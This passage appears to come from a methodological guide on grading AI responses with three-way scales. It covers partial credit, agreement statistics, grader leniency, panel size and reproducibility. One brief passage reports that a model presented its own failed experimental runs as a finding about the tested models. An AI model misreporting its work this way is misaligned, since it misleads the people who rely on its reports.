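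A checklist can also be wrong in ways that graders can't correct. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced people choose the better of two responses while keeping to a given rubric. They picked the right response only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a language model, when guessing would give 50%. An LLM judge got 83.0% right with human-written rubrics and 54.0% with machine-written ones. These were choices between two responses, so the figures don't apply directly to three-way grades, but they suggest that using a model to write the checklist isn't worthwhile unless a person reviews every item.

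The score also depends on how the items are combined. *Prosa* (2026), a test of models in Brazilian Portuguese, pools the yes/no verdicts from all prompts and reports the share that are "yes", so a prompt with 12 items counts three times as much as one with four. If long prompts are also harder, as they tend to be, pooling lowers the score. Calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging gives every prompt the same weight.

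For most small studies, a short list of demands and a single three-way grade is a good compromise. The list makes graders look at the same things, and the rule about essential demands prevents a response that fails the main task from earning credit for details. Graders need to record only the demands a response failed, which takes little extra time.

An overall judgement is also worth collecting during the pilot. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had graders rate research plans before they saw the checklist, and told them not to change those ratings afterwards. Graders of instruction-following can likewise grade by impression first and then apply the procedure. If the impression is "wrong" but the procedure gives "partially correct", as might happen with the blog outline, either the list is missing a demand or the grader is reacting to something the prompt didn't require.

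## Does the middle grade add information?

Once a rubric defines a partially correct response, researchers have to decide how much it counts towards the score, and that choice can change which system ranks first. They may also wonder whether to keep the middle grade, since graders tend to disagree about it more than about the other two.

### What a partially correct response is worth

Suppose systems A and B each respond to the same 100 prompts.

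| System | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Strict score | Half-credit score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 57.5 | 75 |

A leads by 10 points on the strict score, but B leads by 15 on the lenient score and by 2.5 on the half-credit score. If a partially correct response counts v, A scores 50 + 10v and B scores 40 + 35v, so they are level when v is 0.4. In general, if C is a system's number of correct responses and P its number of partially correct ones,

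break-even value = (C of A − C of B) / (P of B − P of A)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the order is the same however much credit a partially correct response gets. Comparing the strict and lenient scores is a quick check, because a system that leads on both also leads at every credit value in between.

When the two scores rank different systems first, the break-even value helps readers choose between them. Suppose it takes you 20 minutes to write a letter. A correct response saves all 20, while a partially correct one that needs 12 minutes of repairs saves eight, or 0.4 as much. A is better for you if your repairs usually take longer than 12 minutes, and B is better if they are quicker.

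Counting a wrong response as 0 is also a choice, because a wrong response can waste time or mislead. If each wrong response did as much harm as a correct one did good, A would score 50 − 40 = 10 and B would score 40 − 25 = 15. B would then score higher even with no credit for its partially correct responses.

With only 100 prompts, some of these leads could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of grades as independent, the 95% margins of error are about 14 points for the gap in strict scores, 12 for half-credit and 13 for lenient. Only B's lead on the lenient score is larger than its margin. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that B produces fewer wrong responses, but not that A produces more correct ones. Comparing the grades prompt by prompt would usually narrow the margins.

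### What an average hides

Some studies code wrong, partially correct and correct responses as 1, 2 and 3 and report the mean. A mean of 1.84 could come from a model that got 42% of responses right and 58% wrong (0.42 × 3 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.84), or from one that got 84% partially correct and 16% wrong (0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 1.84).

Both models have a half-credit score of 0.42, but the first is fully correct on 42 of 100 prompts and the second on none. The second model is useless to a program that can't use flawed responses. An editor who expects to rework every draft might prefer the second model, because its responses usually contain something worth keeping.

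The three shares add up to 100%, so readers can work them all out from the strict and lenient scores, whose difference is the share of partially correct responses. The half-credit score is halfway between the two, so it adds nothing if a study already reports both. If a study reports only the half-credit score, readers cannot recover the other two. The simplest solution is to print the three counts.

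### Do graders agree better with two grades?

The best reason to drop the middle grade is that graders may not be able to apply it consistently. Sharma and colleagues tested this on three AI research assistants from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Nine experts and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether each response satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each rubric criterion. The researchers measured how well the LLM judges matched the experts, first with all three grades and then with "partially satisfied" merged into "not satisfied".

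Sharma and colleagues measured how well the judge's labels matched the experts' using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses that were correct with the share of the experts' uses that the judge found. Macro F1 is the average across labels, so rare and common labels count equally. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three labels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, an average rise of nearly 0.20. They concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

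The rise doesn't show how much ambiguity the middle label added, because macro F1 usually falls when there are more labels, even if the judge is just as skilled. A judge that guesses at random among equally common labels gets 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The same thing happens with a judge that is much better than guessing. Here is an invented set of verdicts on 100 criteria:

| Experts' label | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
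|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Partially satisfied (20) | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 5 | 7 | 18 |

F1 is 0.78 for "satisfied", 0.29 for "partially satisfied" and 0.63 for "not satisfied", so macro F1 is 0.57. After merging the lower two labels, F1 is 0.78 for both remaining labels, so macro F1 is also 0.78. Macro F1 rises by 21 points without any change in the judge's verdicts, because 14 disagreements between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" no longer count.

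Sharma and colleagues also merged labels after the grading, so their experiment can't show how well graders agree when they have only two grades. Graders might agree less than the merged figures suggest, because each would have to decide alone which grade to give a half-finished response. They might also agree more, because they would have only one boundary between grades to consider.

Some of the drop may still be real. The average with two labels, 0.73, is 46% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, while the average with three, 0.55, is only 32% of the way. This correction is rough because it assumes all labels are equally common, which they probably weren't. But it suggests that judges did find the middle label harder, though by less than 20 points.

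More disagreement over labels doesn't necessarily make the score less reliable either. If partially correct responses get half credit, a disagreement between neighbouring grades changes a response's credit by 0.5, while any disagreement on a two-grade scale changes it by 1. In the invented table, the judge and the experts differ on 36 of 100 verdicts with three labels and 22 with two, but the total difference in credit is almost the same, at 21.5 points with three labels and 22 with two.

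The claim about discriminative power (how well the scores separate systems) is easier to check. The table gives the three assistants' scores. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other two, because the half-credit score is halfway between the strict and lenient scores.

| Assistant | Partial counts 0 | Partial counts 0.5 | Partial counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 61.5 | 67.7 | 73.9 |
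| OpenAI | 59.7 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Perplexity | 48.7 | 56.6 | 64.5 |

The order is the same in every column, and the gaps are slightly larger when partial satisfaction counts for nothing. The middle label didn't help rank these three assistants because they had similar amounts of partial satisfaction, which added between 12 and 16 points from the first column to the last. Systems A and B above differ by 25 points on the same measure, so the result for three similar assistants doesn't show that partial grades never help to separate systems.

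Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the labels became easier to apply when the criteria included short examples, such as a study or policy that a response might cite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the examples raised agreement (macro F1) by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three labels and by 1.2 to 2.8 with two. (The paper's text reports a larger gain with two labels, but its figures show the opposite.) When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, about as much as it fell with the third label.

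### Where the disagreements fall

Judges can agree almost as well with three labels as with two. In *SLR-Eval*, three LLM judges gave nine verdicts on each of 39,698 pairs of response and criterion. Kappa among the verdicts was 0.836 with two labels, "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and 0.819 with three. The share of pairs on which all nine verdicts agreed fell from 85.8% to 81.5%.

But the third label was "contradicted", not "partially correct". It meant that a response clashed with the human experts' decision, which is worse than leaving a point out. A clear clash is probably easier to recognise than a partial success. The label was also rare. Even the agent with the most contradictions had only 2.1 per task, out of about 30 criteria, so disagreements about them could hardly affect the overall figure. The result shows that having three labels isn't a problem in itself, but it isn't evidence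 that judges can apply a middle grade.

The extra label added information. Counting each contradicted criterion as −1 lowered the score of one agent, Grok 4.6 at high effort, from 0.304 to 0.223. With only two labels, a reader couldn't have told that some of its failures were worse than omissions.

*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on questions about essays by five Chinese writers. A person and an LLM judge each graded 200 answers from 0 to 3. A 2 meant that an answer covered most of the main points, with small omissions or some irrelevant material. A 1 meant that it covered about half or fewer, or had more serious problems. The two graders disagreed mainly over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2.

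Wu and colleagues describe the choice between correct and incorrect as more robust, since the person and the judge agreed on it for 82% of answers. But they counted 0 and 1 as incorrect and 2 and 3 as correct, which put the dividing line between 1 and 2, where most of the trouble occurred. A disagreement between 1 and 2 changes an answer's score by a third of the scale when all four grades count, and by the whole scale when there are only two. Merging grades helps only if graders can apply the remaining line.

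This matters for the three-way scale because it can be merged in two ways. The strict score depends on the line between correct and partially correct, and the lenient score on the line between partially correct and wrong. Researchers can measure agreement at each line separately in the pilot. If graders mostly agree on which responses are wrong but not on which are correct, the lenient score is more reliable.

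People also agree less on exact grades when the scale has more grades. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two people independently judged answers from an Italian language model. Their kappa was 0.68 with two grades and 0.54 with five. As with macro F1, some of this drop occurs because ordinary kappa counts near misses as full disagreements. In the invented table above, the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.56 with two labels and 0.42 with three.

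Fewer grades don't always mean better agreement when the measure takes account of how far apart two ratings are. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human and average model ratings agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people rated text more consistently on finer scales. Raters could use fractions, so the 2026 study compared ranges of numbers rather than numbers of grades, and it didn't test a scale with two or three grades.

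### When full success is rare

Partial grades are most useful when almost no response is fully correct. Suppose one system gets 4 prompts out of 100 right and another gets 3. These strict scores are too close to rank the two systems. If the first also has 30 partially correct responses and the second has 60, the lenient scores are 34 and 63, and the second system clearly produces at least partially correct responses much more often.

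The Remote Labor Index had this problem when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Graders compared an AI agent's work with that of the freelancer who had originally done the project, and gave one of three grades:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The agent's work is as good as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work is acceptable and better than the freelancer's.

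The middle grade here means full success, and no grade corresponds to partially correct. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects graded 2 or 3, so it is a pass rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so they chose an overall judgement instead. Three graders assessed each piece of work, spending 11.4 minutes on average and writing a justification, and the majority decided.

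Manus, the best agent at the time, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, passed two (0.8%). Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap (1.2% to 5.3% and 0.2% to 3.0%). The pass rate showed that all six agents were very far from doing freelancers' work, but it was too coarse to rank them.

The lowest grade also covered very different failures. According to the graders' justifications, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these problems. An empty file got the same grade as a web game that worked but had amateurish graphics.

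To find differences in quality below the passing standard, Mazeika and colleagues ran a separate comparison. Graders compared two agents' work side by side and judged which piece was closer to acceptable and which was better overall. The researchers converted these judgments to Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, with the human freelancers set at 1,000. Among the agents, Manus scored highest at 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 411, a gap that implies graders would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. ChatGPT agent ranked fifth of six on pass rate but third on Elo. The agents' failed work therefore contained information about which agent was better. A grade for work that a client would accept after changes might have captured some of that information without the extra comparisons.

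The study's agreement figures don't test two grades against three. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time on pass or fail, but only 56.9% of the time in the side-by-side comparison, where the options were the first agent, the second agent or a tie. Outright contradictions, where one grader chose the first agent and another the second, made up only 5.9% of cases. The 56.9% figure measures agreement on which of two agents did better, so it isn't evidence about how well people can grade one response on a three-point scale.

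The 94.4% agreement is also less impressive because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did recheck all the work that had passed, which makes the successes more credible. They also expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

Full success is also rare in other kinds of work, even for recent models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. A test that recorded only whether a model met that standard would show no difference among the six.

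Partial marks can still separate such models, but they don't show how close a model is to doing the job. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric's items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned their marks on the easier items. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

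The choice of tasks also affects how rare success looks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from that round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If researchers remove the tasks that models can do, the pass rate on the rest will stay near zero even as the models improve. Partial marks can still show progress on those tasks.

Partial grades can also help compare systems with high scores. If two systems each get 90 out of 100 prompts right, the first might have nine partially correct responses and one wrong, while the second has one partially correct and nine wrong. Both have a strict score of 90, but the second fails completely nine times as often.

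### Choosing a scale and a score

Collecting three grades makes sense for most studies of instruction-following, even if the headline score uses two. Researchers can merge the grades later, but adding a middle grade later would require grading the responses again. The extra decision takes little time once a grader has read the response.

Two grades are enough when partially correct responses are useless or almost never occur. A pilot can show how common they are. If they make up 3% of responses, the strict and lenient scores will be 3 percentage points apart, and the weight given to partially correct responses will rarely matter.

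Researchers should choose the headline score before they see any results, because someone who knew the grades of A and B could choose a score that put either one ahead. The strict score suits uses where nobody will check or repair the response. The lenient score suits a study meant mainly to measure how often a model fails completely. Half credit is a reasonable compromise for a single summary figure, but it counts two partially correct responses the same as one correct and one wrong, and few studies have evidence that these are equivalent.

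Even without a middle grade, evaluators must choose how to weight tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 2.1% of projects. When Mazeika and colleagues weighted each project by what the freelancer had charged for it, Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 and Grok 4 earned $858. GPT-5 passed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned $1,180.

The report should also say how it treats partial grades in each calculation, because this can vary within a single study. Sharma and colleagues gave a partially satisfied criterion half credit in their main score and no credit in the two-label version. To find which kinds of criterion the assistants failed most often, they counted only "not satisfied" as a failure, which treats a partial success like a full one. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who missed the change could easily combine figures that aren't comparable.

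## How many graders are needed, and how far do they agree?

Graders who apply the same rubric to the same responses still disagree on some grades, so the score depends partly on who did the grading.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 responses. The rows are the first grader's grades and the columns are the second's.

| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
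| Correct | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Partially correct | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 22 | 30 | 100 |

The graders gave the same grade to 40 + 8 + 22 = 70 responses, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of this would happen by luck. If both had handed out their grades at random, in the same proportions, they would both have said "correct" on 0.50 × 0.48 = 24% of responses, "partially correct" on 4.4% and "wrong" on 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 37.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from there towards perfect agreement:

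kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374) = 0.52

Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between correct and wrong the same as one between correct and partially correct. Linear-weighted kappa gives half credit when two grades are one step apart, as they were in 26 of the 30 disagreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.83 and chance agreement to 0.54, so weighted kappa is 0.29/0.46 = 0.63. Quadratic weights give three-quarters credit for a one-step difference, which raises kappa to 0.72.

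Fleiss' kappa extends unweighted kappa to more than two graders. For each response, it takes the share of grader pairs that agree. If three graders give correct, correct and partially correct, one of the three pairs agrees. It estimates chance agreement from each grade's share of all the grades given across responses. Every response needs the same number of grades, but different people can grade different responses.

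Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. If all disagreements count the same, alpha for the table is 0.52. Alpha is 0.72 in the ordinal version, where a two-step disagreement in this table counts three to six times as much as a one-step disagreement.

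| Measure | Number of graders | Uses the order of the grades | Result for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | two, or an average over pairs | no | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | 0.52 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | two | yes | 0.63 |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | no | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | two or more, gaps allowed | yes | 0.72 |

For two graders and three ordered grades, linear-weighted kappa is a good choice because its penalties match the half-credit score. Ordinal alpha suits a larger panel, or one whose members graded different parts of the sample. Doostmohammadi and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 and a Kendall's τ of 0.74. Of the two, only τ takes the order of the grades into account.

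The same 100 pairs of grades give values from 0.52 to 0.72 depending on the measure, so readers need to know which measure each study used before comparing their agreement. Raw agreement can also give a different impression from alpha. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, pairs of human graders gave the same score only 46% to 53% of the time, but their alpha was between 0.67 and 0.72. Most of their scores differed by no more than one step.

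Agreement figures have sampling error too. With 100 responses, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.52 runs from about 0.38 to 0.66. The interval is wider with 30 responses, so a pilot of that size is enough to detect a rubric that isn't working, but not a small improvement to a working rubric.

### Where graders disagree

Specific agreement shows which grades cause the most disagreement, which a single overall figure doesn't. For each grade, it is twice the number of responses that both graders gave that grade, divided by the total number of times they used it. For "correct" in the table, this is 2 × 40 / (50 + 48), or 82%. It is 73% for "wrong" but only 38% for "partially correct", so when one grader marks a response partially correct, the other usually doesn't.

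Merging grades shows which boundary between them is harder to apply. Kappa is 0.64 if "partially correct" is merged with "wrong" and 0.62 if it is merged with "correct". The two boundaries are about equally hard to apply here. Graders disagreed 14 times between correct and partially correct, 12 times between partially correct and wrong, and four times between correct and wrong.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same overall agreement but a very different pattern. The study tested whether models act on false information, and two graders marked 60 replies for harm. A reply got 0 if it ignored, corrected or declined the false claim, 1 if it endorsed the claim as fact, and 2 if it told the user to do something that was itself the loss, such as paying a fake fee. Raw agreement was 70.0%, kappa was 0.536 and linear-weighted kappa was 0.667. When the researchers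 merged grades 1 and 2, kappa rose to 0.933.

Only two of the 18 disagreements were about whether a reply was harmful at all, and the other 16 were about how harmful it was. The grades therefore gave a reliable count of harmful replies but not of the worst ones, and Kanaan and colleagues based their main analysis on the merged grades. They acknowledge that they settled the analysis plan after seeing the data.

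### When nearly every response gets the same grade

Kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree. Suppose two graders each mark 95 of a strong model's 100 responses correct and 5 wrong. They both mark the same 92 correct and the same 2 wrong, so raw agreement is 94%. But they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so it is just 0.37. If each grader had marked half the responses correct, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

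The 0.37 reflects a real weakness in the grading, not just a quirk of the formula. Each grader found five failures, but they agreed on only two. Their grades are good enough to show that the model succeeds about 95% of the time, but they would be poor evidence of which prompts it fails.

With so few failures, one disagreement can change kappa a lot. In another check for *Beyond Belief*, two authors answered four yes/no questions about 50 test items. Their totals imply that they disagreed on one item per question, yet kappa was 0.79 for three questions and 0.66 for the fourth. The paper also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.96 for each question. With two possible grades, this equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds nothing to the raw agreement of 98%. Printing the full table of grades is more useful than any correction.

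Agreement also depends on which systems the graders see. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed more when they compared only systems that were very different, but that agreement didn't improve when they compared only the best ones. A panel that reached a kappa of 0.7 on a mix of good and terrible models may have a lower kappa on two good ones, even if it grades just as carefully.

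### Leniency and the number of graders

A score can be right even when agreement is low. The two graders in the first table disagreed on 30 responses, but their strict scores are 50 and 48 because most of the disagreements cancel out. Another pair could agree on 90 responses and still have strict scores 10 points apart, if the same grader is more generous every time they disagree. Differences in leniency like this don't shrink as the sample grows.

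If k graders each mark the responses to the same n prompts, the variance of the average grade is

variance = item variance / n + grader variance / k + residual variance / (n × k)

Item variance comes from real differences in quality between responses. Grader variance comes from differences in leniency between potential graders. Residual variance covers everything else, such as one grader's reaction to one response, or a lapse of attention.

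Suppose graders' leniency has a standard deviation of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With one grader, leniency contributes a standard error of 5 points to the score, however many prompts that grader marks. Using three graders reduces this to 5/√3, or about 2.9 points. The table shows the full standard error, assuming standard deviations of 40 points for items and 25 for the residual.

| Prompts | One grader | Two graders | Three graders |
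|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Two graders who each mark 300 responses give a more precise score than one grader who marks 1,000, with 400 fewer grades in total.

Graders can divide the prompts among themselves instead of all marking the same ones. If three graders give 300 grades in total by each marking the same 100 responses, the standard error is 5.1 points. If they instead divide 300 different prompts at random, 100 each, the error falls to 4.0, because the score still averages over three people's leniency but covers three times as many prompts. Some overlap is still useful, because without it nobody can measure agreement. If all three mark 30 shared prompts and split another 210 between them, again giving 300 grades, the error is about 4.2. With 60 shared prompts and 120 others, it is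 about 4.5.

Few researchers seem to plan panels this way. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 language technology conference papers in which people judged longer pieces of model-written text. The median panel had three graders, and 23% of the papers didn't give the number. None used a power analysis, which calculates in advance the sample size needed to detect a given difference.

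A small panel gives a very poor estimate of how much graders differ. If three graders' average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.6 to 31 points. Because this range is so wide, researchers should report each grader's score separately so readers can see the spread.

### When leniency cancels out

Leniency matters much less when researchers want to know which of two systems is better, as long as the same graders mark both. Suppose a lenient grader would give system A 75 and system B 65, while a strict grader would give them 65 and 55. If each grader marks both systems, both find a gap of 10 points. If the lenient grader marks only A and the strict one only B, the gap becomes 20 points, and if they swap, it disappears.

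In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used professional translators' assessments of machine translation to simulate many repeats of the same study, and checked how often a repeat preserved every significant difference between systems. Even trained translators differed in harshness and could disagree on whether an error was minor or major. The researchers strongly recommend giving all the systems' outputs for one input to the same grader. They also recommend dividing the work equally among graders, so that no one person's standard dominates.

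In their data, when two translators each ranked the systems on a single document, the average Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. When they ranked the systems on all the documents they shared, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Graders who often disagree about individual items can therefore still agree well about which system is better once their grades are averaged.

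Leniency affects a comparison when it raises one system's score more than another's. This can easily happen with three-way grades, because lenient and strict graders differ mostly on flawed responses. Suppose a strict grader marks 50 of system A's responses correct and 10 partially correct, and 40 of system B's correct and 35 partially correct. A more lenient grader might accept half of the partially correct responses as correct. If only correct responses count, A's score then rises from 50 to 55 and B's from 40 to 57.5, which puts B ahead even though both graders marked both systems. Researchers can check for this by calculating the gap between the systems separately for each grader.

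Another remedy is to adjust the grades afterwards, by subtracting each grader's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that grader's scores. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, since it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. The adjusted score also no longer shows the share of prompts a model followed, which studies of instruction-following are usually meant to report.

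Some studies try to remove unreliable graders instead. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing machine translation into two Namibian languages, would put 5 to 10 translations of known quality into each session and filter out graders who misrate them. Such items can catch inattentive graders, but they are less likely to reveal leniency if they are plainly good or bad, since lenient and strict graders would mark those the same.

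### More prompts or more grades for each response?

With a fixed budget, grading a response a second time means grading one prompt fewer. Riley and colleagues recommend a single grade per item and as many items as possible. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from five data sets, finding that more than ten ratings per item, within a total of 1,000 ratings, were enough to capture the range of people's opinions.

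The two sides measured different things. Translators look for errors, and a second translator mostly repeats the work of the first. The 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues used labels for safety, toxicity and offensiveness, where people disagree because they have different views, and some of its measures compared the whole spread of opinion. The best design varied even within that study. To detect a difference in accuracy against the most common label, the most efficient design used one rating per item for social media comments and 40 for conversations with chatbots.

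Judgements of taste can require even larger panels. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, needed about 200 listeners for a stable ranking of five systems but only about 100 for seven. This may be because the ranking had to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems, which misses that threshold, but only to 0.96 with seven, which meets it.

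Grading against a rubric is more like finding translation errors than judging offensiveness, so most instruction-following studies can sensibly collect one grade for most responses and several for a shared subset. The main exception is open-ended prompts, which graders may interpret differently.

Pandita and colleagues' 2026 study also shows that treating every grade as if it came from a different person can make the evidence for a difference between systems look stronger than it is. With 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the calculation left out who gave each rating and 0.045 when it included this information. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally accurate.) For the social media comments, including this information raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference from 500 to 2,500.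 A strict grader is strict on every response, so 300 grades from three people contain less information than 300 grades from 300 people.

### Combining several grades

Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed explain how they resolved disagreements between graders. Among those that do, majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and reaching a consensus (17%).

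A majority vote gives each response one of the three grades, which is useful for reporting counts or checking an LLM judge, but two graders who judge alike can outvote the third every time. Suppose two graders accept the same 70 of 100 responses as correct, while the third accepts only 58 of them. The majority vote gives a strict score of 70, while averaging the three graders' scores gives 66.

The average uses every grader's judgement, and the variance formula above applies to it directly. But it doesn't show which grades a particular response got. An average of 0.5 could mean that all three graders found the response partially correct, or that each gave it a different grade.

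The majority rule in the Linköping study has the same ambiguity. The study gave responses without a majority the middle grade, so in about 234 of 3,600 cases "partially correct" means that the graders disagreed. The middle grade is a reasonable compromise because it is the median of the three, but it makes the strict score lower and the lenient score higher than if another grader had settled those cases as correct or wrong. A separate count of responses without a majority would let readers tell the two meanings apart.

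Discussion can correct plain oversights, such as a missed requirement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), three authors labelled 299 responses separately, discussed the conflicts, and then each chose their own final labels. The majority label became the standard for testing an LLM judge, which matched it 92% of the time. The risk of discussion is that the most confident person persuades the others, so researchers should also keep the grades from before the discussion and calculate agreement from those.

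When two graders disagree, a third can decide the grade. Kanaan and colleagues gave a third grader 20 replies without revealing that the first two graders had agreed on ten of them. The third grader gave those ten the same grades, which made the third grader's other decisions more credible. For disagreements that the third grader didn't see, the researchers used the lower grade.

They then repeated their main analysis with each set of grades. A warning message cut the odds that a model acted on a false claim by a factor of 3.97 with the combined grades, 3.50 with the first grader's and 3.09 with the second's. The test was partial because only the first grader's marks existed for one of the two models. This check requires no further grading, and if a conclusion holds for every grader separately, the method of combining the grades hardly matters.

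### Would another panel get the same result?

Graders on the same panel share a rubric, training and often an employer, so they can agree with each other and still differ from everyone else. In *M-GATE*, three LLM judges agreed with each other 57% to 61% of the time, more often than the human graders did, but one of the human graders matched those judges only 37% to 42% of the time. A panel of only the LLM judges would have shown good agreement without revealing that people scored differently.

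The direct test is to repeat the study with new graders. The ReproHum project has organised many such repeats of published human evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest, two of which had very different outcomes.

In the first evaluation, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. In the second, two people decided whether definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors. The table gives the original and repeated results. For the definitions, it shows the percentage in which both graders found an error.

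| Study | System | Original panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| Readability | new system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Readability | older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |
| Errors in definitions | SVM | 16% | 57% |
| Errors in definitions | GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| Errors in definitions | DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The new readability panel graded everything more harshly but ranked the systems in the same order. Differences in leniency cancel out when they affect all systems about equally, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the scores.

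The second result was not reproduced. The original graders found errors in four times as many DExperts definitions as SVM ones, but the new graders found hardly any difference. The new pair also agreed with each other less, though few readers would guess from the agreement figures that the result had changed so much. Belz and colleagues report how often both graders found an error and how often at least one did, and the difference is the share of definitions on which the pair disagreed. It averages 20% for the original pair and 24% for the new one, so raw agreement was 80% and 76%. Fleiss' kappa works out at about 0.60 and 0.47.

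Belz and colleagues used language models as a check, and the models ranked the systems in the original order. The researchers therefore think the original result is more likely to be right, but they stress that the new graders may have been an unusual pair rather than careless, which is a risk with a panel of only two.

In the repeats from 2023 to 2025, larger panels tended to give more repeatable scores. Belz and colleagues measure repeatability by the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, adjusted for small samples. They call a figure up to about 10 good and one above about 30 poor. The figure was below 23 in 13 of the 14 cases with seven or more graders. In the other case, more than 130 graders counted contradicted facts, and the figure was 85. Panel size may not be the only reason larger panels did better, because the largest ones mostly made simple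 choices between two texts.

In the most encouraging case for three-way grading, only three graders scored summaries 0, 1 or 2. Two new panels of three repeated the evaluation, and the figures for its three criteria were 2.8, 7.2 and 9.9. A small panel using three grades can therefore produce repeatable results when the task is clear enough. Seven of the eight most repeatable evaluations offered three options or fewer.

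### What a report has to publish

Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 details of how the study was done, which others would need to repeat it. They counted any mention of a detail, and the median paper had seven. Only about half included the graders' instructions, and 46% reported agreement between graders.

The ReproHum teams started by trying to copy every detail of the original studies and later gave this up as unworkable. They now accept small differences, on the grounds that a sound result should survive them. Each team fills in a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, before it begins. For a study with three-way grades, the report or its data files should include:

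- every prompt and response, any reference answers, and the names and settings of the models;
- the rubric as the graders saw it, with its examples and any rulings added during the pilot;
- the number of graders, how the researchers found, trained and paid them, which languages they speak, and whether any of them co-wrote the paper;
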